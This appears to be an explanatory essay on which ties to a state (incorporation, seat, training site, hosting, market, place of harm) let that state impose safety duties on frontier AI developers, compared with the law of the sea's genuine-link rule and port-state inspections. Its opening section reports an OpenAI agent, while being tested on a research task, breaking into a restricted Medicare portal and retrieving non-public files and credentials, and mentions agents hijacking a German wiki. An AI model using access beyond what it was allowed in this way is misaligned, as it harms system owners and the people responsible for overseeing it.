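# Which Ties to a State Make a Frontier AI Developer Answerable for Safety

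## The ties between an AI system and a state, and how to tell a real duty from a formal one

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company rarely operates in only one country. It may be incorporated in one state, make its decisions in a second, train its models in a third and sell them in many others. A state that wants to require the developer to guard against accidents or misuse needs a jurisdictional link, which is a connection between the state and the developer or its system that the state uses as the basis for legal duties. Some links give a state real power over how carefully a developer works, while others require little more than a registered address and an annual form.

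In June 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased model as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent found a way into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that the public cannot see. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records. The company learned of the breach in August and told the government on September 10. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes how OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary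 inquiry in Sydney on October 6.

OpenAI had several ties to Australia, but none compelled anyone from the company to come. It had not released the model there or anywhere else, though the limited harm was to an Australian server. The company also has users in the country, and OpenAI's help page *The Australian Online Safety Act* acknowledges obligations under that law, which covers illegal and harmful content, not the training of agents. OpenAI and its rivals also want public acceptance in Australia for data centers and research labs. Australia had called on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to attend, but he declined and the company offered Kwon. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported in November that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. OpenAI seems to have sent Kwon more to protect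 its business than to perform a legal duty.

### The possible links

Eight connections between a developer and a state matter for what follows.

- Incorporation: the state under whose law the company exists as a legal person. The company may have nothing there but a filing agent and a mailbox.
- Seat: the place from which people really run the company and decide what to train and when to release it.
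- Place of training: where the chips stand that produce the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model.
- Registration: an entry in an official list, which need not involve any judgment about safety.
- License: official permission without which an activity is unlawful, and which the authority can refuse or withdraw.
- Hosting: keeping the weights on servers and running the model there, perhaps for users on another continent.
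- Place of sale or use: where the customers are.
- Place of harm: where the damage happens, whether or not the developer has a single customer there.

Incorporation, registration and licensing are legal acts, and a developer can often obtain them without moving any engineers. The other five ties depend on where people, machines, customers and victims are. A state can have one of these ties without the others. In the Medicare case, the damage came from a model the company had not yet released, so a rule about products on sale in Australia would not have covered it.

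Registration, licensing and certification are different ties, though people often treat them as the same. A motorist deals with all three. The number plate records who owns the car, the driving license is permission that a court can take away, and the inspection certificate records an examiner's finding that the brakes met a standard on a certain day. For AI developers, registration tells an authority who the developer is and how to contact it. Licensing requires the authority to decide whether the developer may operate, and certification requires the authority or a private examiner to check whether a standard has been met. A statute's labels are not a reliable guide to which of these it creates. If an office may refuse to register a developer that fails a safety test, and the developer may not operate unregistered, the register is a licensing scheme. A license that the office grants to everyone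 who pays the fee is closer to registration.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into the powers to make rules, to judge cases under them, and to enforce the result by arrest, seizure, inspection or closure. The usual grounds for making a rule are territory (the conduct happens on the state's soil), nationality (the actor is its citizen or company, wherever it acts) and effects (conduct abroad does substantial damage at home). Lawyers dispute the effects ground more than the other two, because almost anything done online has some effect almost everywhere.

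The classic case on the limits of these powers arose in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turkish people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, found that Turkey had broken no rule of international law. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could therefore apply its criminal law to the collision at sea, but it could arrest the officer only because he came ashore. Later treaties changed the law on collisions, but that limit on enforcement still holds.

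A state may therefore lawfully make a rule that it cannot enforce. Australia could forbid developers anywhere to let an agent break into an Australian server, and the effects ground would probably support that rule. But Australian police could not enforce it at an office in San Francisco without American help, and courts generally do not collect another government's criminal fines. Australia has to collect any fine from someone or something in Australia.

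Existing criminal law is hard to apply to AI agents, even before the question of enforcement arises. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, lawyer Blaine Hattie pointed to the federal offense of unauthorized access to restricted data, but called AI agents a poor fit for it. An agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent, so a prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge on the part of the company, about an act it may have neither directed nor foreseen. A government review after the breach suggested a "failure to prevent" offense, which would apply where a company's model does harm and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would then have to show what the company did rather than what anyone meant, which seems much easier to prove, but Australia would still have to enforce the law against a company in San Francisco.

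### Four questions for any link

Every case in the chapters that follow faces the same four questions.

A tie to a state creates a real duty if it requires the developer to do more for safety than file papers. A rule that makes a developer restrict what its agents can reach on the internet during training meets this test, but a rule that makes it name a contact person does not. Australia had few rules that met it in June 2026. "We have no federal oversight of AI models", the evaluation expert Rebecca Johnson told The Straits Times for *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two days, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report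 about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked.

A state has reach over a developer if it holds a person, an asset, a permit or a supply that the developer needs. Supplies here include customers, chips and electricity.

One test of a real duty is whether an authority can inspect the developer and does so. Australia did badly on this test in the Medicare case. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. The company wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The cybersecurity team opened the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That first message reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials,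 but OpenAI's public account of September 28, as IT-Online relayed it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a longer look at the logs, but a government that cannot inspect has to rely on what the company tells it.

One test of a real duty is whether giving up the link would cost the developer more than complying. Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, thinks Australia is weak here because a small market is easier to leave, as she says in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026). She expects the government to use its planned fines for social media companies, up to A$109.2 million, as a rough benchmark for AI. Smaller fines would seem too lenient, and much larger ones might deter investment.

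A little notation shows how the questions fit together. Let C be the cost of complying with a duty, L the loss from giving up the link, F the penalty that the state can actually collect, and p the chance that it detects a breach and collects. A developer that cares only about money will comply when

C < L and C < p × F.

If the first condition fails, the developer leaves or breaks the rule, whichever is cheaper. If only the second fails, it stays and breaks the rule. Reach determines F, checking determines most of p, and comparing L with C gives the cost of escape. Whether the duty is real has to be settled before any of these, because both conditions may hold for a duty that only requires filing a form. The developer then complies formally but works no more safely than before.

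Suppose that compliance costs A$50 million and the fine is the A$109.2 million that Shen mentions. With a one-in-five chance of detection and collection, the expected penalty is about A$22 million, so ignoring the rule is cheaper. With a three-in-five chance, it is about A$66 million, so complying is cheaper, provided that leaving Australia would cost more than A$50 million. The compliance cost and the probabilities are invented. Raising the fine above the cost of leaving Australia adds little deterrence if the developer has no property or staff there, because it can leave the fine unpaid and lose only the market.

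Companies care about things besides money, and about money in other countries. Kwon's apology, for example, addressed investors and regulators well beyond Australia. The inequality tests only what a link can do by itself, so it will understate what a frightened or conscientious company does anyway.

### Why a link should count at all

A tie can give a state power over a developer without being a good reason for the state to give it orders. If a developer's only payment processor were in a small state, that state could extort nearly anything from the developer, but nobody would call its demands legitimate. There are four better reasons for a state to give a developer orders.

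One tie is control. A safety rule must change the conduct of the people who choose the training tasks, the safeguards and the release date, which favors the state where the developer has its seat. The ability to prevent harm is close to control but not identical, since a data center operator can cut the power to a training run it does not direct. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Australian agencies could only harden their websites, as Kwon advised Australian organizations to do. The developer could prevent the breach at its source, so a state that could give the developer orders could have required it to.

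The reason governments find easiest to explain to voters is that a company should follow a country's rules if it benefits from the country, by earning money there or using its power grid and courts. Benefit would not be enough alone, though, because the company might just as well repay it in taxes.

A tie based on foreseeable harm protects people who have no vote in the state where the developer is based. In the Medicare case, this tie is stronger than the server's location alone suggests, because a company that gives an agent questions about medicine spending in Victoria can expect it to visit Australian government websites. However, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations around the world of incidents with its agents. If every state where such an organization is based could write its own rules for training, the developer would face dozens of sets of rules, some of them contradictory.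 This is a serious objection to detailed training rules, but a much weaker one to a duty not to break into computers or a duty to tell the victim promptly, because nearly every state would require the same thing.

Incorporation does poorly on all four. It brings the company some benefit, chiefly legal personality and limited liability, but the state of incorporation may control nothing and be unable to prevent any harm. The law of the sea addresses a similar worry by requiring a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies.

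### One developer, five states

A hypothetical developer is incorporated in state A and has its executives and researchers in B, its training cluster in C, the servers that run its finished model in D, and most of its paying customers in E.

| State | What it can ask | What it holds | What leaving costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (incorporation) | Almost anything on paper, by nationality | The company's legal existence | Lawyers' fees and some tax |
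| B (seat) | Safety plans, testimony, access to staff and records | Executives, researchers, bank accounts | Moving the people who build the models |
| C (training) | Inspection of the cluster, limits on training runs | Chips and electricity | High during a run, lower between runs |
| D (hosting) | Security for the weights, shutdown of the service | Servers and the copies on them | Low if another host has room |
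| E (sale) | Tests before sale, incident reports, fines | Revenue and future customers | The whole of E's market |

Suppose that A orders the developer to let outside examiners test each new model. Nationality gives A valid grounds for the order, but the developer can reincorporate elsewhere within months. If E makes the same test a condition of sale, the developer risks most of its income by refusing. E has never inspected the training cluster, but it can require disclosure as a condition of market entry. B doesn't need to bargain over market access because it can summon the executives, who can comply only by changing what the company does. But B may be reluctant to make demands of a profitable industry that it hosts.

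C can stop a training run only while it is under way. Once the run ends, the developer can copy the weights to D, leaving C with idle chips. If C tightens its rules, the developer may move the next run to a state with looser ones, which United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* calls regulatory arbitrage. D can shut down its own servers, but if the developer has kept a copy of the weights elsewhere, this interrupts the system only until the developer finds a new host.

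If an agent being trained in C breaks into a hospital's computer in E, a rule in E that covers only models on sale there would not apply, but a rule that covers everything done by companies selling there would. Australia's plan is closer to the second kind of rule. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the mandatory safety rules would bind AI companies operating in the country, according to TRT Haber's *Avustralya, yapay zeka şirketlerine yeni güvenlik kuralları getiriyor*, a Turkish report. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Australia thành lập cơ quan quản lý an toàn AI* adds that the standards would require security controls during both development and deployment. The government plans to bring them to parliament in 2027.

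A developer that sells nothing in E would fall outside such a rule but could still damage the hospital. The place of harm is the only link on the list that a developer can't escape by moving, but it gives the injured state no leverage over the developer. Australia's government seems aware of this problem. It is encouraging AI companies to train their models in Australia because, Information Age reports, it believes this would give its authorities more "access and influence".

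## The genuine-link rule for ships and what courts have made of it

A ship on the high seas is outside every country's territory. The law of the sea therefore gives it a nationality, usually through registration, so that some government is responsible for it. The state that registers the ship, called its flag state, must ensure that the ship is seaworthy and properly crewed, and has almost exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. But shipowners choose where to register, and can pick a state where they have no office, crew or other business. Treaties since 1958 have required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. No treaty in force defines the term, so courts have had to work out what the link requires and what happens to a ship without one.

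### From a man's citizenship to a ship's flag

The best-known case on links of this kind concerned a person, Friedrich Nottebohm, a German citizen who had lived and done business in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a month after war began in Europe, Liechtenstein made him a citizen and waived its rule that applicants must first live there for three years. He went back to Guatemala, which later entered the war, arrested him in 1943 and took his property. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on his behalf. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1955, by eleven votes to three, that Liechtenstein could not bring the claim because Nottebohm had no real attachment to the country. He had not settled there or moved his business there. Liechtenstein could go on treating him as a citizen, but Guatemala did not have to accept that status in a claim against it.

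The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts treaties, proposed a similar arrangement for ships in 1956. Its draft let each state set its own conditions for registration, but required a genuine link "for purposes of recognition of the national character of the ship by other States". A ship whose link was too weak would have stayed on the flag state's register, but other states could have refused to recognize its nationality. Some lawyers had wanted a stricter test that required the owner to be a citizen of the flag state or a company based there. According to *Flag States* (Barnes, 2015), that idea lost support because shipowning companies could easily move between countries and governments objected to strong limits on their sovereignty.

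Governments meeting in Geneva in 1958 kept the genuine link requirement and deleted the words about recognition. Article 5 of their Convention on the High Seas requires a genuine link and, as one example of what that involves, says the state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. Churchill (2000) points out in *The Meaning of the "Genuine Link" Requirement* that the French text calls for a *lien substantiel*, a substantial link. Even the adjective is therefore uncertain, since a link can be genuine without being substantial.

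The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea splits this sentence between two articles. Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registration and requires a genuine link, but does not mention effective control. Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas, except where treaties expressly provide otherwise. Article 94 puts effective control first in a list of the flag state's duties. The flag state must keep a register, apply its law to the captain and crew, have the ship surveyed, check the officers' qualifications and hold an inquiry into serious accidents. Its rules must conform to generally accepted international standards. If another state has clear grounds to think that a ship is not being properly controlled, it may report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate.

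This move changed what "genuine link" could mean. In 1958 effective control was the treaty's only example of a link, so a state that never inspected a ship seemed to have none. Since 1982 the article on registration, Article 91, has required a genuine link without mentioning control. One can conclude that the link must now be something other than control, since otherwise Article 91 would only repeat Article 94. One can also conclude that every flag state must now control all its ships, however weak its link to them, and that failing to do so breaches a duty without affecting any ship's nationality.

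### A condition or a duty

Suppose a shipowner in Hamburg wants to register a tanker in an island state that has no ship inspectors. If the genuine link is a condition of registration, the island must refuse until it has some real connection with the tanker, such as local owners, a local crew or a working inspectorate. If the link is a duty that follows registration, the island may register the tanker immediately but must then control it properly, which means hiring inspectors or paying someone else to inspect. A state faces the same choice with companies. It could refuse to incorporate an AI developer that has no researchers there, or incorporate the developer and then supervise it.

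The best argument for a condition is that registration always creates some link, so, as Barnes observes, the treaty would not need to require a genuine one if registration were enough. Churchill agrees that a genuine link takes more than registration, but he finds no single compulsory test. A state may rely on the nationality of owners or crew, or on its ability to control the ship. If it relies on control, it must have the means in place when it grants the flag, including enough qualified people to survey ships and check crew certificates. Churchill wrote for the International Transport Workers' Federation, the union body that campaigns against flags of convenience, so his sponsor had an interest in a strict rule. His conclusion is less strict than the federation's own test, which depends on where a ship's real owners are.

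Ownership is a poor guide to control, which favors the duty reading. A state can keep a foreign-owned ship safe through regular surveys and the threat of striking it off the register, while a local owner may run a dangerous ship even with an office near the maritime ministry. It is also hard to claim that a state has no link with a ship it actually controls.

### What the courts decided

The International Court of Justice could have settled the matter in 1960 but did not. The UN shipping agency, then called IMCO and now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), had a 14-member safety committee on which at least eight members had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third in the world by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the agency's assembly elected neither to the committee in 1959. Opponents argued that foreigners owned most of these ships, which therefore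 had no genuine link with Liberia or Panama. The Court advised, by nine votes to five, that the assembly had misapplied the agency's founding treaty. It interpreted "the largest ship-owning nations" as those with the most registered tonnage, so it did not need to consider the genuine link. The opinion still helped open registries, which accept owners with little or no other connection to the state, because their ships counted regardless of who owned them.

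The leading judgment is *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the court in Hamburg that the 1982 convention created. The *Saiga* was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but the French text of the judgment, *Navire « SAIGA » (No. 2)* (1999), lists an owner in Cyprus, a manager in Glasgow, a charterer in Geneva and a Ukrainian captain and crew. On October 27, 1997, the *Saiga* refueled three fishing vessels in Guinea's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. The next morning, Guinean patrol boats attacked and seized the tanker south of that zone. Guinea unloaded nearly 5,000 tonnes of fuel, and a court in Conakry convicted the captain of smuggling.

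Saint Vincent took Guinea to ITLOS over the seizure of the *Saiga*, and Guinea replied that the ship did not have Saint Vincent's nationality. Guinea first argued that the registration had lapsed, because the ship was seized after its provisional certificate expired on September 12 and the permanent one dated only from November 28. Saint Vincent compared the certificate to a passport, whose holder remains a citizen after it expires. ITLOS treated the ship's nationality as a question of fact and found that Guinea had not disproved it. The tribunal held it against Guinea that the government had not questioned the flag for almost a year and that its own prosecutors had summoned Saint Vincent as the party liable for the captain's acts. The question was closer than the result suggests, since Mensah (1999), in *Separate Opinion of President Mensah*, thought that the registration had lapsed, although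 he voted with the majority.

Guinea's other ground was that the ship had no genuine link to Saint Vincent. It argued that a flag state cannot do its duty unless it has jurisdiction over the ship's owner or operator, and that Saint Vincent had none over a company in Cyprus or Glasgow. Saint Vincent pointed to a local company that represented the owner, and to yearly surveys by classification societies, the private bodies that inspect ships for owners and governments. ITLOS held that the genuine-link requirement is meant "to secure more effective implementation of the duties of the flag State", and not to give other states a test for challenging a registration. It also found too little evidence that the link was missing in this case. On the merits, ITLOS held that Guinea had no right to apply its customs law in the exclusive economic zone and had used excessive force, and it awarded Saint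 Vincent about $2.1 million.

In August 2009, according to the American Society of International Law, Guinea-Bissau arrested the Panamanian tanker *Virginia G* for refueling foreign fishing vessels in its exclusive economic zone. Guinea-Bissau, like Guinea, denied that the ship had a genuine link to its flag state. In its 2014 judgment, ITLOS again refused to treat the link as a condition for granting a flag. It added that the link requires a state, once it has registered a ship, to exercise effective control over it so that the ship operates by generally accepted international rules. García-Gallardo and Mizzi, two lawyers in Brussels, reported that the tribunal also found a genuine link between Panama and the *Virginia G*. Guinea-Bissau had been entitled to board and arrest the tanker, but it broke the convention by confiscating the ship and its fuel and by failing to notify Panama.

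If the link amounts to a duty of control, a 2015 ITLOS advisory opinion helps show how demanding that duty is. A group of West African states had asked what a flag state must do about vessels that fish illegally in other countries' waters. The tribunal described a duty of due diligence, which is a duty of conduct. The state must do its utmost to prevent illegal fishing, but it has not broken the law merely because one of its vessels fished illegally. Heidar (2026) explains in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, a speech he gave as president of the tribunal, that the flag state must prohibit such fishing, have mechanisms to monitor and enforce the ban, and investigate when a coastal state reports a vessel.

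A state with 300 fishing vessels might therefore meet its duty in a year when five of them poach, if it tracks the fleet, prosecutes the five captains and answers the coastal state's letters. It would breach the duty over even one poaching vessel if it ignored the coastal state's letter. The duty can also become stricter without a new treaty. In a separate opinion, Judge Jin-Hyun Paik argued that later fishing agreements help to define what diligence requires, because the convention requires flag states to follow generally accepted rules. ITLOS seems to have adopted much of this reasoning in its 2024 opinion on climate change, where it used the IMO's rules on ships' emissions to specify what a general duty to prevent pollution involves.

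### Why a weak link does not void a registration

One reason is the drafting history. The 1956 draft would have let other states ignore the flag of a ship without a genuine link, but governments removed that clause. Article 94 instead provides for a report to the flag state. The other reasons are practical. A ship that lost its registration would have no nationality, so any state could exercise jurisdiction over it but none would have a flag state's duty to keep it safe. And if a weak link were enough to disregard a flag, a coastal state that wanted to seize a tanker could decide for itself that the link was weak. Guinea did not object to the link until about a year after its patrol boats had fired on the ship.

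Other defects can defeat a claim to a flag. A state may not register a ship already registered in another state, except under some charter arrangements, and a forged certificate confers no nationality. In 2001 ITLOS declined to hear Belize's claim over the fishing vessel *Grand Prince* because Belize had not shown that it was still the vessel's flag state. Barnes adds that good faith arguably forbids a state to register a ship it knows will be used to break international law. But no tribunal has yet accepted the argument that a ship lacked a genuine link.

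Judged by the four questions of the first chapter, a flag is a strong link on duty, because Article 94 requires far more than a filing. But the duty falls on the state and reaches the owner only through that state's own laws. A flag state also has some reach over an owner, who needs its certificates to trade and can lose them. Checking is weaker, because the flag state, or a classification society acting for it, examines the ship, and a foreign government that finds fault has to send its complaint to the same flag state. Escape is easy, since an owner can usually move to another register once the ship's voyage is over. Incorporation is an even weaker link for AI developers, because no comparable treaty obliges the state of incorporation to supervise what they do.

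### The 1986 attempt to define the link

Governments tried once to define a genuine link, in the UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, which they concluded in Geneva in February 1986. The convention has three tests. The ownership test requires the flag state's laws to provide for its citizens to share in owning its ships to a degree sufficient for the state to exercise effective control. The crewing test requires a "satisfactory part" of the officers and crew to be citizens or residents. The management test requires the shipowning company to be established in the flag state or have its principal place of business there. Failing that, it must have a representative there who can answer lawsuits and meet the owner's financial obligations.

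These tests are easier to pass than they look. A state may choose between the ownership and crewing tests, and only the management test always applies. The convention gives no percentage for ownership or crew. It also lets a state consider how many trained sailors it has, and count them across a company's whole fleet. A tanker with foreign owners, a foreign crew and a local representative could probably satisfy a lenient flag state's version of the rules. Barnes thinks such open-ended wording would not restrict states' freedom to grant their flags even if the convention came into force.

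The convention has never entered into force. It needs at least 40 states, which together must have at least a quarter of the world's merchant tonnage, and only about 15 have joined. The tonnage condition gave the large open registries considerable power over a treaty aimed at them. They had little reason to support it, and nor did those who wanted to end open registration, because the text was so weak. Judging by ITLOS's own cases, a stricter version would probably have changed a lot. Tullio Treves, then a judge of the tribunal, observed that the *Saiga* and four fishing vessels in later cases had all changed flags at least once and had only modest connections with the states whose flags they flew.

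### Refusing to recognize the flag of an unwilling state

Some maritime lawyers now argue that the *Saiga* judgment leaves other states more freedom than it seems to. Their argument concerns flag states that could control their ships but deliberately do not. The registers of these states knowingly accept unsafe or deceptive ships, including tankers of the shadow fleet, which carries oil in breach of sanctions. Older critics of open registries questioned whether a small state could control a large foreign-owned fleet. That criticism has lost force because a small state can hire competent inspectors around the world and remove bad ships from its register.

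The argument begins from the purpose of exclusive jurisdiction. Other states do not interfere with a foreign ship at sea because its flag state has undertaken to control it. If the flag state refuses to do so, it can no longer exclude them. The ship would keep its registration and nationality, much as Nottebohm kept his citizenship, but other states would not have to treat the flag state's jurisdiction as exclusive. There are precedents for this. In 1826 Britain authorized the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because the Greek authorities could not suppress their attacks. In 1854 France refused to recognize a Swiss maritime flag because, it argued, a landlocked state could not control ships. Both cases, however, concerned states that were unable, rather than unwilling, to exercise control, and both are far older than the modern treaties.

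The obvious objection is *Saiga*, where ITLOS said that Article 94 does not let a state that finds evidence of poor control over a foreign ship refuse to recognize the ship's right to fly its flag. Under the article, the state may report the evidence to the flag state. The tribunal also pointed out that governments had dropped the recognition clause in 1958.

Supporters reply that ITLOS conflated two questions: whether a registration is valid and whether other states must respect the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. They also read the 1958 deletion differently. El Salvador proposed it because it thought the clause violated state sovereignty, and no other delegation spoke about the provision in the final debate. On this view, governments were protecting their right to register ships as they pleased and did not mean to shield a state that refuses to control its ships. Supporters also argue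 that the duty to investigate complaints under Article 94 does not establish what may follow when a state ignores every complaint.

Heidar's speech gives the reply some support. He says that ITLOS has not yet had to decide what follows if a flag state is unwilling or unable to exercise control, and that its case law leaves the question open. A speech does not have the authority of a judgment, but a president of the tribunal would presumably not call the question open if *Saiga* had plainly settled it.

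Article 92 seems a harder obstacle than *Saiga*. It allows exceptions to the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction only where a treaty expressly provides them, and no treaty makes a flag state's unwillingness an exception. ITLOS took this limit seriously in the *Norstar* case. Italy had a Panamanian tanker arrested in a Spanish port for selling fuel to yachts on the high seas. In 2019 the tribunal held that Italy had violated the freedom of navigation by applying its criminal and customs law to those sales. Supporters could answer that the *Norstar*'s business was lawful, while the ships they have in mind break safety rules. But they would still be asking a court to recognize an exception that no treaty expressly provides.

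They would also have to prove unwillingness. A government may have hired a private company to run its register and know little about the ships it admits. Supporters therefore recommend that a state first send formal reports under Article 94 and raise the matter with senior officials, and refuse recognition only after the flag state has persistently failed to act. These steps would make abuse less likely, but the state that wants to board the ship would still judge whether the flag state had failed.

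### Ships steered from another country

Crewless ships make the genuine link harder to apply, because the person in command may never set foot on the ship or in its flag state. The IMO distinguishes four degrees of automation. First- and second-degree ships have sailors aboard, even if someone elsewhere steers. A third-degree ship has no crew aboard, and an operator controls it from a shore center. A fourth-degree ship makes its own decisions, although Stępień and Rivera León (2025), in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*, note that the technology still needs at least a human supervisor on land.

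Coastal police are used to stopping a ship, questioning its captain and detaining both in port. They can tow away a crewless ship, but its operator may be thousands of miles away in a country with no duty to help them. The flag state can cancel the ship's certificate, but it likewise cannot send officers into a control center in another country without that country's permission. Stępień and Rivera León expect an "autonomous flag of convenience" to appear, as owners of substandard crewless ships look for registers with few checks.

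Suppose a Filipino operator in Norway remotely steers a Panamanian ship into a trawler on the high seas. Article 97 of the 1982 convention permits criminal proceedings over a collision only in the flag state or the accused's state of citizenship. If a remote operator counts as a person in the service of the ship, Panama and the Philippines may prosecute, but Norway may not, even though the operator and the control center's records are there. Norway could argue that the conduct took place on its territory, but the drafters assumed that the person at the helm was at sea, and the article makes no exception for conduct on a state's territory.

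Stępień and Rivera León propose giving jurisdiction to the state where the control center stands, or to the state where the company that owns the center is registered. The center's location is a much better test. Norwegian police could enter a control room in Bergen, preserve its records and order the operator to stop the ship. The state where the company is registered might hold only its articles of association, which would bring back the mailbox problem. Stępień and Rivera León also suggest treaties that would let a coastal state treat shore staff as if they were in its own waters, with duties of extradition and assistance to make this effective.

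They also propose, more radically, letting jurisdiction move to whichever state can best enforce the law in a given case. That might be the coastal state while the ship is in its port and Norway while the ship is at sea. This suits the facts, but a rule must also establish who decides which state is best placed. Otherwise, two states could both prosecute the operator, or each could wait for the other to act.

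Bouyayachen, in *Is the Captain a Code?*, would keep the flag state responsible but change what a genuine link requires. The flag state would have to be able to supervise and audit the software, remote controls and data systems that direct the ship, wherever the servers are. Being unable to do so would be initial evidence that it had failed to exercise effective control. This proposal builds on the duty of due diligence in the 2015 opinion and needs no new treaty. Bouyayachen expects flag states to argue that they cannot inspect servers in other countries, and replies that their duty to control the ship does not depend on where the servers are. That is a fair answer about duty, but it gives the flag state no power to inspect those servers. The flag state would have to make access a condition of registration, so that an owner who refused auditors access would lose the flag.

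An owner who disliked that condition could take the ship to a less demanding register, so the proposal works only if most registers adopt it. Jurisdiction based on the control center's location is harder to avoid. To move the center abroad, the owner would need trained operators, secure communications and a government willing to host them. That is probably cheaper than moving a shipyard, but it costs much more than changing a flag.

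## Flags of convenience and how port inspections make duties bite

Shipowners can change flags much more easily than they can avoid ports. A tanker has to load and unload somewhere, and the port state can send an inspector aboard and hold the ship until the owner repairs it. European governments have coordinated these inspections since 1982. Their records also give a fair idea of whether other ships are safer than those under flags of convenience, which is what critics call open-registry flags that owners choose to cut costs or avoid rules.

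### How an open registry makes money

An open registry sells a nationality and the paperwork that goes with it to owners whose ships may never visit the flag state. Private companies based in the US state of Virginia run the registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, while a government agency runs Panama's. The owner typically sets up a company to hold the ship, shows that the ship has passed a survey, and pays a registration fee, then a yearly fee based on tonnage.

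Raina's *A Unified Understanding of Ship Nationality in Peace and War* lists what the owner gets in return: very low fees, relief from tax on the ship's earnings, freedom to hire a crew of any nationality, and lighter scrutiny of safety and crewing. The freedom to hire may be worth more than the low fees. If each sailor cost a hypothetical $2,000 a month less than one hired at home, the owner of a ship with a crew of 20 would save $480,000 a year, and more with a larger fleet.

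A flag state can earn very little from its registry. The Cook Islands projected only about NZ$66,000 a year, even though some 50 aging tankers joined in 2024. A state that earns so little can't pay for many inspectors, and a company that runs a registry for fees on each ship has a reason to admit doubtful ones. The largest registries have more to lose from a bad reputation. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) describes them as round-the-clock service businesses that compete on compliance and predictable prices.

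UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports in *Maritime and other transport* (2026) that at the start of 2026, ships under Liberia's flag could carry 447 million tons (about 18% of the world fleet's 2.5 billion), those under Panama's 350 million (about 14%) and those under the Marshall Islands' 318 million (about 13%). The biggest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) found that 70% of the world's capacity sailed under a foreign flag, and that Japanese owners registered 84% of theirs abroad.

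### What happens when a ship reaches port

The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) began as an agreement among 14 European countries. It now covers 27 maritime authorities, including Canada's, and has suspended Russia's. The Paris MoU (2026) describes its inspections as a way to enforce international rules when the owner and the flag state have failed to do so.

An inspection starts with THETIS, a database hosted by the European Maritime Safety Agency. It holds each ship's details, certificates, port calls and past inspections, and sorts ships into high, standard and low risk, as the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile* explains. The rating depends on the ship's age, type, flag and record, and on the record of the company that operates it. UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a ship insurer's circular, explained that the system compares 36 months of defects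 and detentions across a company's fleet with the regional average. One neglected ship can therefore lead to more frequent inspections of the company's other ships.

Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship becomes due for inspection five to six months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months. Once that period ends, the port state must inspect the ship. It must also inspect after certain serious events, such as a collision on the way to port, however recent the last inspection was. It may choose to inspect after a crew complaint.

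The inspector checks the ship's certificates and walks through the bridge, engine room and living quarters. If something suggests that the ship doesn't match its papers, a more detailed inspection follows. High-risk ships get an expanded inspection anyway, as do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old. The inspector applies treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions, so the checks range from lifeboats to employment contracts.

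Member states of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found at least one defect in 60% of them, according to its annual report, *Port State Control* (2026). Fire safety was the largest category of defects, with 1,609 in fire doors and similar openings alone. Most defects don't stop a ship from sailing, but inspectors detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections. A detained ship stays until the owner has dealt with the dangerous defects, although the port may let it sail to a repair yard if the work can't be done locally.

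Detention is a better deterrent than a fine of the same size because it forces the owner to make repairs, whereas an owner who pays a fine may still save money by leaving the fire doors broken. The owner of a detained ship also loses its earnings. If the ship earns $20,000 a day, five days in port cost $100,000 on top of the repairs. Delaying the work then saves very little unless the owner expects inspectors to miss the defect.

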